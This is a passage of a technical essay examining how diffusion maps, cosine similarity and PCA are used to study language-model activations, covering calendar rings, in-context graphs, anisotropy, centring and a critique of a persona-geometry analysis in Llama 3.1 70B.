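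Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days represent the time of day. Adding a clock time to the prompt shifted the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Moving an activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. In about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty gaps between them. A diffusion map of such data could still show a circle if the walk moves mainly between neighbouring days, so the plot alone is not enough to show that the model represents a continuous quantity.

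### Graphs learned from a prompt

A model's activations can also take on a structure that appears only in its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" to the points of a grid or ring. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B with the sequence of words visited by a random walk on the grid, or with random pairs of neighbouring words on the ring. They averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and applied PCA. With enough context, the first two components reproduced the grid or ring.

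Park and colleagues link this to the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbours on the graph have similar activations:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The constant pattern has zero energy. The patterns with the next lowest energies, orthogonal to it and to each other, form the graph's spectral embedding. Park and colleagues prove that if the activations minimise the energy without collapsing to fewer dimensions, the activations' first two principal components are the first two patterns of this embedding.

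On a ring, these patterns are also the diffusion coordinates of a walk on the graph, apart from their scale. For a single coordinate z, the energy is 2zᵀ(D − A)z, where D contains the number of neighbours of each word. Every word on a ring has two neighbours, so D = 2I and P = A/2, and D − A and P have the same eigenvectors. On a grid, the corners have fewer neighbours than the middle, so the match is only approximate. So in this experiment, PCA of the activations recovers the diffusion map of a graph the researchers chose.

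Park and colleagues also placed the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The first two principal components still showed the usual order of the days, and the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. Anyone looking only at the first two would have missed it, which is the same risk as in the arithmetic comparison.

ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation of the grid. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Some copy information from the previous token, and others use it to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. Together they can predict a valid next step without a map of the grid. Disabling the 32 heads that attend most strongly to the previous token cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30 and disrupted the grid in the PCA plot.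 Disabling 32 randomly chosen heads left accuracy at about 0.85.

The previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so copying from it mixes each word's activation with those of its neighbours. The post imitated this by giving each word a random vector e and adding the average of its neighbours' vectors:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i

One round was enough to make the grid appear in PCA. Each round multiplies the vectors by I + P, where P is the Markov matrix of the walk on the grid. This multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue λ by 1 + λ, so slow patterns grow and those with eigenvalues near −1 almost vanish. For a ring of ten words, one round raises the expected share of variance in the two slowest patterns from 22% to 60%.

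This doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, since the heads copy from the start. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory, in which the activations move towards slowly varying patterns on the graph as the context grows and from layer to layer.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in four other open models and tested whether those models could use the learned structure. The models saw a walk on a four-by-four grid, then examples of a rule such as "move two steps down", which they had to apply to a new word. They answered correctly about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' activations also reflected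 the grid less faithfully in the examples of the rule than during the walk.

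## Cosine similarity and diffusion distance

Cosine similarity compares two activations directly, while diffusion distance compares them by way of all the other points in the sample.

### High cosines and chains of neighbours

For vectors of length one, squared distance is 2 − 2 cos(x, y), so the Gaussian kernel depends only on cosine similarity:

K(x, y) = exp(−2(1 − cos(x, y)) / ε)

With ε = 0.1, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.82, a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.37 and a cosine of 0.9 gives 0.14. A cosine of 0.5 gives 0.00005, almost the same as for a cosine of 0. The kernel therefore keeps the differences between high cosines but discards those between low ones, so long distances in the map have to be rebuilt from chains of near neighbours.

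Expanding the square in the definition of diffusion distance shows how it does this:

Dₜ(i, j)² = P²ᵗ(i, i)/π(i) + P²ᵗ(j, j)/π(j) − 2P²ᵗ(i, j)/π(j)

The last term sums the probabilities of all 2t-step routes from i to j. Two points are close if these routes are likely compared with the routes from each point back to itself.

On an evenly sampled circle of n points, π is 1/n everywhere, so the squared diffusion distance between points i and j is 2n times the difference between the probability that a walk from i returns to i and the probability that it reaches j. The probability of reaching j never increases as the angle between i and j grows. Cosine similarity and diffusion distance therefore rank all pairs in the same order, apart from ties. The table uses the earlier ring of 12 months, where the walk stays in place half the time.

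| Months apart | Cosine similarity | Diffusion distance, t = 1 | Diffusion distance, t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.74 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.76 |
| 6 | −1 | 3.00 | 2.15 |

At t = 1, all pairs of months at least three apart are equally distant, because one-step walks from them never end at the same month. For large t, only the first pair of eigenvectors matters, and diffusion distance becomes proportional to the straight-line distance across the circle.

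### When the rankings differ

Suppose 111 points lie 3° apart along an arc that covers 330° of a circle. The two ends are 30° apart across the opening, so their cosine similarity is 0.87. Two points 15° either side of the arc's midpoint have the same cosine similarity. With ε = 0.01, a random walk almost never jumps the opening, so it has to follow the arc to get from one end to the other. After a long walk, the diffusion distance between the ends is about seven times that between the two middle points.

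A sparse gap between crowded regions has a similar effect. If two equal groups of points lie on an arc with an empty 10° gap between them, the points on either side of the gap have a cosine similarity of 0.985, the same as two points 10° apart within one group. If the walk rarely crosses the gap, ψ₁ is close to 1 in one group and −1 in the other. The points across the gap then stay about 2λ₁ᵗ apart in diffusion distance, while the distance between the two points within a group soon falls close to zero. *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* reports this kind of disagreement between Euclidean and diffusion distance for pairs of personas.

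Adding prompts that fill the gap would greatly reduce the diffusion distance across it but leave the cosine between the two edge points at 0.985.

### From local cosines to lengths along a curve

Measuring distance through near neighbours makes sense if similarity is more meaningful at short range than at long range. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, prove a theorem that gives conditions under which it is.

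They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between them. For example, the distance between two years could be |x − y|, and the distance between two dates could be the number of days between them, going the shorter way round the calendar. They assume that an activation is a sum of parts, one for each feature present in the input. Each part is a unit vector multiplied by a strength, and the theorem is about these unit vectors, not the whole activation.

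The theorem has two main premises:

- **Continuous correspondence.** Each value z has its own unit vector φ(z), different values have different vectors, and φ(z) changes continuously with z. (The set of values must also be compact, which for years or dates means closed and bounded.) A range of values then becomes a curve, and a cycle becomes a loop.
- **Local similarity.** For values closer than some threshold, the cosine between their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values. The function g must be smooth, with a negative slope at zero.

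The conclusion is that any path of finite length L through the feature's values corresponds to a path of length

√(−2g′(0)) × L

along the representation. The factor is the same everywhere, so the shortest paths along the representation recover the feature's own distances, up to a choice of unit.

The main idea of the proof takes two lines. A vector has cosine 1 with itself, so g(0) = 1, and for nearby values the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d². The squared straight-line distance between the vectors is therefore

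‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Each short step along the curve is thus about √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the matching step between values. The error in this approximation vanishes as the steps get shorter, so adding them up gives the theorem in the limit.

The premise places no condition on cosines at long range. Suppose the month at angle θ has the vector

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ) / √2

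Two months separated by an angle d have a cosine similarity of (cos d + cos 2d)/2. This is zero both for months two apart and for months six apart, so cosine similarity does not distinguish them. For small d it is about 1 − 1.25d², so length along the loop is √2.5, or about 1.58, times the angle. Measured along the loop, months six apart are therefore three times as far from each other as months two apart.

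A diffusion map of these 12 points also separates the two cases. With ε = 0.5 and t = 4, the diffusion distance is 1.32 for months two apart and 1.83 for months six apart. The order is right, but the ratio is 1.4 instead of 3.

### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on three features: years of the twentieth century, dates and colours. The data for years came from token activations in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, to isolate the part of each activation that concerned the year. The data for dates and colours came from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. Only the test on years therefore used a language model's internal activations.

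They linked each point to its nearest neighbours, using the smallest number that kept the graph connected, and measured shortest paths through the graph.

| Feature | Assumed distance | Agreement with path length |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Difference in years | No regular linear relationship |
| Years | Difference in log(2019 − year) | Correlation 0.99 |
| Dates | Days apart around the calendar | Correlation 0.97 |
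| Colours | Angle between hues | Weak support |

The years were in nearly perfect order along the curve (rank correlation above 0.99) but unevenly spaced. On the logarithmic scale, 1998 and 1999 are about six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year.

They adopted the logarithmic scale after the simpler one had failed, which weakens the evidence from the correlation of 0.99. For a feature with values along a line, some rescaling will always make the distances match, because one can define the distance between two values as the length of the curve between them. The match is interesting because the formula is so simple. A stronger check would be to repeat the test with the same formula on another model, replacing 2019 with that model's release date.

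For dates and colours, Modell and colleagues found that the embeddings usually matched a simple distance only after projection onto their first few principal components. They doubt that the discarded components are mostly noise, since these often showed clear structure. They argue that the similarity encoded by the model is much richer than a distance such as the number of days between two dates. A good fit after projection therefore shows that the embeddings contain the calendar, but it does not show that distance in the full space matches that number.

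*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) provides later support from Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. After reducing the activations to 64 dimensions, they drew a smooth curve through the averages and a similar curve through the model's average output probabilities. They compared distances between answers on the output curve with two measures of distance between activations.

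| Task | Correlation with length along the activation curve | Correlation with straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this advantage is automatic, because both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so lengths along them tend to rise together even if the spacing differs. The intervention experiment is better evidence. When Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along the curve, the most probable answer passed through the days in order, whereas moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that were not adjacent.

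Neither study used diffusion distance. They support building long distances out of short ones, but a random walk does this differently from a shortest path.

### Many routes and false shortcuts

Path length depends on a single route, so one bad link can make it very inaccurate. Modell and colleagues warn that false short cuts in a nearest-neighbour graph can cause enormous errors, and that researchers often have to remove such links by hand. *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2024) calls them shortcut edges, meaning links between distant neighbourhoods of the underlying shape. They tend to appear when noise moves a point into the space between two parts of a curve.

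In *Spectral Connectivity Analysis*, Lee and Wasserman (2008) measured how much diffusion distance helps by comparing two points on a spiral that were 0.60 apart in a straight line and 3.46 apart along the curve. They generated 1,000 clean spirals and 1,000 noisy ones, and linked all points less than 0.15 apart.

Noise usually shortened the estimated path by about 15%, but in some samples it created a shortcut that reduced the path's length by about 75%. The distribution of changes in diffusion distance had a single peak and about half the variance of the changes in path length. Shortcuts had little effect on diffusion distance because far more routes followed the spiral than crossed between its turns.

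With noise and a fixed linking distance, the shortest-path estimate got worse as the sample grew. Larger samples contained more short cuts, which moved the estimated length towards the straight-line distance of 0.60.

Diffusion distance loses this protection where there are few alternative routes. After four steps, the two ends of the earlier line of 12 points have a diffusion distance of 2.98. Adding one ordinary link between them turns the line into a ring and reduces the distance to 0.72. Averages for 12 months or 21 personas resemble this case more than a densely sampled spiral, so their diffusion distances can depend heavily on a few links.

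A random walk can also help find bad links. *Efficient Representations of Signals in Nonlinear Signal Processing* (2021) uses a walk that restarts at random to give each link a "neighbour probability", then removes links with low values. A simpler check for a small set of activations is to delete each link in turn and see whether the diffusion distances change sharply.

Diffusion distance differs from path length even without short cuts. On the 330° arc, the path between the ends is 11 times as long as the path between the two middle points, but the diffusion distance is only about seven times as large. Unlike path length, diffusion distance also shrinks as t grows and depends on density. Lee and Wasserman describe two points as close when a path through a dense region connects them. The phrase "distance along the manifold" in *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* therefore describes diffusion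 distance only loosely.

### Dominant directions in language models

Cosine similarity has a different weakness. Language models often add nearly the same large vector to all their activations, which raises the cosine similarity even between unrelated ones. If the activations were spread evenly over all directions, the average cosine between random pairs would be about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found an average of about 0.6 between random words in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, rising to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy, and often describe the activations as lying in a narrow cone.

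A few coordinates can account for most of the average cosine similarity between activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated each coordinate's contribution in four older models, including BERT and GPT-2. In one layer, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed 88% of the average.

Activations in newer models also lie in a narrow cone. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied 21 language models with up to 14 billion parameters, using sentences in ten languages. The average cosine similarity between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 in the layers compared. The models best at transferring skills between languages were among the most anisotropic, so the narrow cone is a problem for some measurements but not necessarily for the model.

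*Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the token embeddings of six large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an even more extreme case in Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. The final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999. The average was only 0.453 for the means of the same model's token outputs, so the choice of activation can matter more than the choice of model.

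### What a diffusion map inherits

A simple model shows what a shared vector does to both measures. Let each activation be m + u, where m is the same for every input and u is specific to that input. Suppose that u is at right angles to m and is always r times as long. If c is the cosine between two of the specific parts, the cosine between the full activations is

(1 + r²c) / (1 + r²)

For r = 0.1, unrelated inputs with c = 0 get a cosine of 0.990, and closely related inputs with c = 0.8 get 0.998. All the useful variation is in the third decimal place, though the order of the pairs is unchanged. The squared distance between the length-normalised activations is

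2(1 − c) × r² / (1 + r²)

Without the shared vector m, the squared distance would be 2(1 − c), so m divides every squared distance by the same number, here 101. If the kernel's bandwidth is set from the median distance or from distances to nearest neighbours, it shrinks by the same factor and the walk is exactly the same. If the bandwidth is fixed in advance at ε = 0.25, the two pairs get weights of 0.92 and 0.98, so they are hardly distinguishable in the walk. Removing m changes the weights to 0.0003 and 0.20.

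A constant shared vector therefore has little effect on the adaptive recipe in *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals*, even though the recipe has no centring step. Holmström and colleagues provide some evidence that neighbours in real models are similarly stable. They scored, from 0 to 1, how much languages mix among each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean activation changed the score by only 0.003 on average, although individual neighbours could have changed without affecting it.

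A dominant direction that varies between inputs is more harmful, because it changes which points are neighbours. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) tested four language models on 1,200 sentences in five languages. The sentences expressed 40 properties, such as "hot", grouped into ten domains. Godoy Ortiz checked whether the average cosine was highest for pairs about the same property, lower for pairs from the same domain, and lowest for pairs from different domains.

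The original activations, averaged over each sentence, gave this order in only two layers of one model. They were instead organised largely by language. The order appeared consistently across the models only after the activations were centred and their four leading principal components removed. The table shows how often, halfway through each network, the nearest of 40 candidate sentences in another language was the correct match (chance is 2.5%).

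| Model | Original activations | After removing leading components |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 17.5% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 34.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 22.0% | 33.0% |

A diffusion map of the original activations would use these same neighbours, so its leading coordinates would probably separate the languages. That would describe the activations correctly but be of little use to someone studying meaning. More diffusion steps would not help, because they would blur the differences within each language before those between languages.

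Rescaling every direction to equal variance also introduces a bias. Under such a distance, exact translations were still the closest pairs, but freely worded sentences about the same property were farther apart than sentences from different domains. Godoy Ortiz attributes this to the rescaling, which enlarges differences in wording that lie along directions with little variance.

Reducing the activations with PCA before looking for neighbours can discard useful information. In many of the models that Holmström and colleagues studied, two principal components held 98% of the variance in some layers. A classifier using only the leading components identified a token's language no better than chance, while one using only the discarded directions was 96% to 99% accurate. A diffusion map built after such a reduction could not recover the lost information at any bandwidth or diffusion time.

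The nearest neighbours may also share something trivial. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in 24 models, using 2,048 web texts. For one text about ice climbing, many of the ten nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Seven of the same ten were also nearest neighbours at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but none remained at layer 30 of Llama. Agreement between models therefore shows that the neighbours aren't random, but not that they reflect what a text is about.

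### The effect of centring

Centring subtracts the average activation from every activation, which removes the part they all share. Its effect on a diffusion map depends on when it happens.

| Measure | Effect of centring |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Values change, and the order of pairs can change |
| Diffusion map without length normalisation | None, because all distances stay the same |
| Diffusion map, centred before length normalisation | Neighbours can change |
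| Diffusion map, centred after length normalisation | None, because all distances stay the same |

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) illustrates why it matters whether vectors are centred before their lengths are normalised. It examines the dot products between a fixed reference vector and the vectors that GPT-2 small uses to score possible next tokens. Length normalisation without centring made these dot products nearly unrelated to their original values, but they stayed strongly correlated when the vectors were centred first.

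Many researchers now centre activations before calculating cosines. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did so for 5,000 nouns in eight language models, subtracting a separate mean for each layer and type of prompt. Centring can greatly reduce cosines. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked the average embedding of groups of AI agents over successive runs, and centring reduced the cosine between consecutive averages from about 0.96 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

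However, centring doesn't always improve the comparison. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared the geometry of 169 demographic groups in a language model with survey data. At layer 17, centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301. But within each of the three types of group tested, such as combinations of age and political party, it lowered the correlation by 0.04 to 0.08. The researchers needed comparisons within types, so they left the activations uncentred.

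Centring also makes cosine similarity depend on the sample, as diffusion distance already does. If the sample contains only two different activations, their cosine after centring is always −1, however similar the originals were. In a larger sample, adding many texts in one language or on one topic moves the mean, which changes the cosine between activations already in the sample.

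## Personas in Llama 3.1 70B

Lukas Bongartz's *Diffusion Geometry for LLM internals* compares straight-line distance with diffusion distance inside Llama 3.1 70B as the model plays 21 roles. Some pairs of roles were equally far apart in a straight line but had very different diffusion distances, and Bongartz concludes that the model's personas lie on a curved surface. The experiment began as an attempt to reproduce an earlier result, the assistant axis.

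### The assistant axis

Anthropic describes the helpful assistant as one of many characters that a language model learns to imitate from its training text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five versions of the instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. They used another model to score how fully each answer stayed in character, then averaged each role's middle-layer activations over all tokens in the suitable answers.

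They applied PCA to these averages. In all three models, the leading component ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' normal answers, given without a role, lay close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis directly, as a difference between averages:

assistant axis = average activation for normal answers − average over all fully played roles

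Its cosine similarity with the leading component was above 0.60 at every layer.

The axis also affects behaviour. Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more willing to claim to be someone else. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues replaced each activation h with

h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length one. If the activation's position along the axis is below the threshold τ, this raises it to τ, and otherwise it changes nothing. Applied to layers 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, it helped cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing overall performance on four tests of ability.

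Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to assume that a single direction represents the assistant, because a model may store some of the information nonlinearly. A diffusion map could in principle detect nonlinear structure.

### Twenty-one roles and 3,000 tokens

Bongartz had Llama 3.1 70B answer in 20 roles and counted its normal answers as a twenty-first persona. The roles fell into three categories: assistant-like (such as reviewer), intermediate (such as teacher) and role-playing (such as sage). Each answer had at most 128 tokens. Bongartz recorded the residual stream at all 80 layers and randomly sampled 3,000 tokens, or about 143 per persona if they were spread evenly. The random walk used the essay's usual settings of unit-length activations, 64 neighbours per token and an adaptive bandwidth, with no separate density correction.

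In a PCA baseline at layer 40, the leading component accounted for over 40% of the variance between the 21 averages, and the assistant axis separated assistant-like roles from role-playing ones. This seemed to confirm the earlier result, but Lu and colleagues had also tried Llama 3.1 70B and found that its leading component did not clearly distinguish assistant-like roles.

The choice of roles may explain the difference. Lu and colleagues list the ten most extreme roles on Llama 3.3 70B's leading component, five at each end, and Bongartz's much smaller set of roles includes at least seven of them. Choosing roles from the two ends increases the share of the variance that comes from the contrast between them. It also leaves fewer roles in between, so two groups are more likely to appear.

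The answers also differ in style, so the walk might separate them by style rather than by persona. In Bongartz's published examples, the normal answer and the reviewer's answer both use bold headings, while the hermit's answer opens with a stage direction and continues in metaphors.

A result from Lu and colleagues makes this a serious possibility. They fed the answers from Gemma 2 27B to the version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant. The three leading components were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. Lu and colleagues infer that the model learns these directions before assistant training, but the result would also be expected if the components mostly reflect the wording of the answers, since both models processed the same text. One could test this by pairing every role's instructions with the same fixed answers and comparing the activations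 on those answers.

### An eigenvalue of 0.83

At layer 50, the eigenvector ψ₁ separated assistant-like roles from role-playing ones. Its eigenvalue was about 0.83, which gives a relaxation time of about six steps. Bongartz describes this as the number of steps a walk takes to get from the assistant-like region to the role-playing region.

The contrast fades to about a third of its original size in six steps, since 0.83⁶ is 0.33. If a walk switches between two equal regions with probability φ at each step, the contrast between them has eigenvalue 1 − 2φ. An eigenvalue of 0.83 gives φ = 0.085, so the walk takes about 12 steps on average to cross from one region to the other.

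Data without any groups can have an eigenvalue of this size. Suppose 3,000 points evenly cover the surface of a ball, and each step of the walk moves to one of the 64 nearest points with equal probability. By symmetry, a step multiplies the expected value of each coordinate by the average cosine of the angle moved, so each coordinate is an eigenvector with that average cosine as its eigenvalue.

The average cosine is about 0.84 for the five-dimensional surface of a six-dimensional ball, and about 0.67 for a ten-dimensional surface. Whether 0.83 is surprisingly high for the persona tokens therefore depends on their intrinsic dimension, which the essay doesn't estimate. Comparison clouds with the same covariance and the same number of neighbours, 64, would give a suitable baseline.

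### From the third eigenvector to the first

Bongartz calculated the same F-ratio as in the arithmetic experiment, this time for each of 20 eigenvectors at each of the 80 layers. The strongest separation was in ψ₃ at layers 20 to 40, then briefly in ψ₂, and then in ψ₁ from about layer 40 to layer 65. Bongartz interprets this as a change from a fine-scale feature of the activations to a coarse-scale one.

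An eigenvector's number depends on the other eigenvalues as well as its own. Suppose the persona contrast has eigenvalue 0.80 at every layer. If two unrelated contrasts, such as punctuation against words, have eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.84 at layer 30, personas appear in ψ₃. If those two fall to 0.76 and 0.72 by layer 50, personas appear in ψ₁ with the same eigenvalue as before.

Such a swap could also explain why the personas seem to separate suddenly. Bongartz plotted each role's average value of ψ₁ and found no pattern until layers 35 to 40, where the categories abruptly diverged. But ψ₃ had been separating the same categories since about layer 20, so the jump is at least partly a change in the order of the eigenvectors. Bongartz aligned the eigenvectors' signs, but that doesn't correct for reordering.

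One remedy is to use the same 3,000 tokens at every layer and match eigenvectors by the similarity of their values rather than by number. *Unsupervised manifold learning of collective behavior* matches the eigenvectors of two diffusion maps this way, using inner products. A researcher could then follow the persona contrast through the layers and plot its eigenvalue. Two eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix, so it would be safer to match them as a pair. If the eigenvalue stayed level while the eigenvector's number changed, the researcher could infer little about personas from the move from ψ₃ to ψ₁.

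The search itself is another concern, because 80 layers and 20 eigenvectors give 1,600 F-ratios. For 21 independent role averages in three categories, with normally distributed values and no real difference between categories, the probability of an F-ratio above f is

(1 + f/9)⁻⁹

About 80 of 1,600 values would exceed 3.6 by chance, and one would exceed 11.4. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a band of high values across 20 layers is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be.

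Calculating the F-ratio on tokens instead of role averages would inflate it. In the extreme case where all tokens of a role have the same value, the ratio would be more than 160 times as large, even though the tokens would add no information about the categories. To get a fair threshold, one could shuffle the category labels among the roles, keeping each role's tokens together, and record the highest F-ratio in the whole search. Repeating this many times would show how high the maximum gets by chance.

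### The fading in the last layers

After layer 65, the categories converged on ψ₁. Bongartz suggests that the model stops representing who is speaking as it prepares to predict the next token.

Evidence from other models is mixed. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) compares distances between personas with differences in their behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, its best measure ranked 68.2% of test cases correctly at layers 12 to 16 and 65.8% at layers 20 to 24, a small decline. *DPN-LE* (2026) reports that high and low levels of personality traits separate more clearly in the deeper layers of Llama 3 8B, though it used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks rather than the residual stream.

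*Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to break activations into features. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the tested personas shared 57 features at layer 7, 38 at layer 15 and 22 at layer 23, so the personas became more distinct with depth. The intervention by Lu and colleagues worked best at layers 56 to 71 of Llama 3.3 70B, which overlap with the layers where the separation Bongartz found fades.

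The persona contrast in Llama 3.1 70B may have moved to a later eigenvector, rather than disappeared, as the activations came to depend more on the next token. Bongartz does describe a return from coarse to fine scale. A linear classifier could test whether the persona information is still present at layer 75. It would be if the classifier recognised the category from that layer's activations for questions and roles absent from its training data.

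### From unequal distances to curvature

Bongartz compared the straight-line and diffusion distances between the personas' averages for all 210 pairs. Many pairs were 0.25 to 0.35 apart in a straight line, but their diffusion distances ranged from 0.3 to over 1.5. At similar straight-line distances, two roles from the same category had lower diffusion distances than two from different categories. Bongartz argues that the surface must be curved, because the two distances would be proportional on a flat one.

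The premise is false even for evenly spaced points on a straight line. After a long walk, diffusion distance depends almost entirely on ψ₁, which is proportional to cos(πx/L) at position x on a line of length L. This function is steep in the middle of the line and nearly level at the ends. The diffusion distance between two points a tenth of the line's length apart is therefore 6.4 times as large in the middle as at an end, which is more than the fivefold range in the persona data.

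Groups in a flat plane also reproduce the difference between categories. Take the two parallel lines from the comparison with PCA, at the narrow bandwidth where the walk almost never crosses between them. Consider two pairs of points near the middle, both one unit apart:

| Pair | Straight-line distance | Diffusion distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two points on the same line | 1 | about 0.5 |
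| Two points facing each other across the gap | 1 | about 2.2 |

Replacing each line with a dense cluster would have a similar effect. Maggioni and Murphy (2018), in *Learning by Unsupervised Nonlinear Diffusion*, prove that when clusters are coherent and well separated, there is a range of diffusion times at which distances within clusters are small and distances between clusters are large. The result doesn't require curvature. Bongartz's plot is therefore good evidence that the walk tends to stay within a category, but it can't show whether the points lie on a curved surface or in flat groups.

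Maggioni and Murphy also describe a limit, with many points, a narrow kernel and a short diffusion time, in which diffusion distance does approximate the length of the shortest path along a surface. In that limit, distances on a flat, unbroken surface would be close to proportional, as Bongartz expects. Maggioni and Murphy point out that clustering happens far from this limit, and a walk that mixes across the main division of the data in a few steps is probably far from it too.

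Bongartz does not report the diffusion time used for the distances, although a few extra diffusion steps can greatly increase the difference between categories, as they did for the four points in two pairs.

*A Multiscale Environment for Learning by Diffusion* (2021) defines the largest diffusion distance within any cluster and the smallest between two clusters. Comparing them would make a sweep over t easier to interpret. If the between-cluster distance is larger over a wide range of t, the grouping does not depend on one convenient value of t.

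Testing for curvature requires comparison data with the same groups but no bending within them. One could generate Gaussian points for each category with that category's mean and covariance, and repeat the analysis. If the plot looks the same, the groups are enough to explain it. If not, the next step would be to apply PCA to small neighbourhoods within one category and check whether the main directions turn steadily from one neighbourhood to the next.

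Scaling to length one puts all the tokens on a sphere, but the sphere's curvature is too slight to explain the plot. For two points 0.35 apart, the path along the surface is only 0.5% longer than the straight line.

### Averaging before measuring

Bongartz's distances are between averages over many tokens, and averaging alone can create a mismatch. The average of a role's diffusion coordinates describes where a walk ends up if it starts from a random token of that role. The average activation describes only the centre of the role's tokens, and two roles can have the same centre even if their tokens are in different places.

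The three points on a line from the first worked example show this. Suppose all of one role's tokens are at B, in the middle, while half of another role's tokens are at A and half at C. Both roles' averages are at B, so the straight-line distance between them is zero. But the distance between their average diffusion coordinates at t = 1 is 0.37. The line is flat, so the two distances differ only because the roles' tokens are spread differently.

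This could matter for personas if, for example, a theatrical role alternates between stage directions and speech while a reviewer keeps to one style. Measuring both distances between individual tokens, then averaging each, would remove the problem. Comparing only answers to the same question would also prevent differences in subject matter from affecting the result.

In the essay's plot of ψ₁ against ψ₂, ψ₂ spreads out the assistant-like roles more than the second principal component did, with evaluator and facilitator near one end and researcher and interpreter near the other. Bongartz warns that this spread may be an accident of having only 21 roles. One could split the questions in half and build a map from each half. If the roles kept the same order along ψ₂ in both maps, sampling noise would be an unlikely explanation, but finding out what ψ₂ represents would still require more roles.

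### Two thousand personas in smaller models

Xu and colleagues tested for curvature more directly, using about 2,000 personas and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged each persona's activations over 40 questions and subtracted the average for the same questions without a persona. They then linked each persona to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest paths through the resulting graph.

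About 60% of random pairs had a path more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line. Xu and colleagues interpret high ratios as curvature, but paths through a graph are longer than straight lines even in flat data, because they zigzag between points. On a square grid with links only between adjacent points, the path between opposite corners is 1.41 times the straight-line distance. If each link points about 34° away from the destination, the ratio is already 1.2. Their path lengths also stretch some directions more than others, which can change the ratio without any curvature.

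Their second measure, Ollivier–Ricci curvature, compares the neighbours of two linked points x and y:

κ(x, y) = 1 − W(x, y) / d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between x and y, and W is the smallest average distance x's neighbours must move to become y's neighbours. The curvature is positive if the two sets of neighbours are closer together than the points themselves, as on a sphere, and negative if they are farther apart, as on a saddle.

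Professional personas, such as teachers and doctors, tended to have positive curvature and formed dense clusters. Fictional characters tended to have negative curvature and were more isolated. The difference in curvature remained when Xu and colleagues compared personas in regions of similar density, so uneven density alone doesn't explain it.

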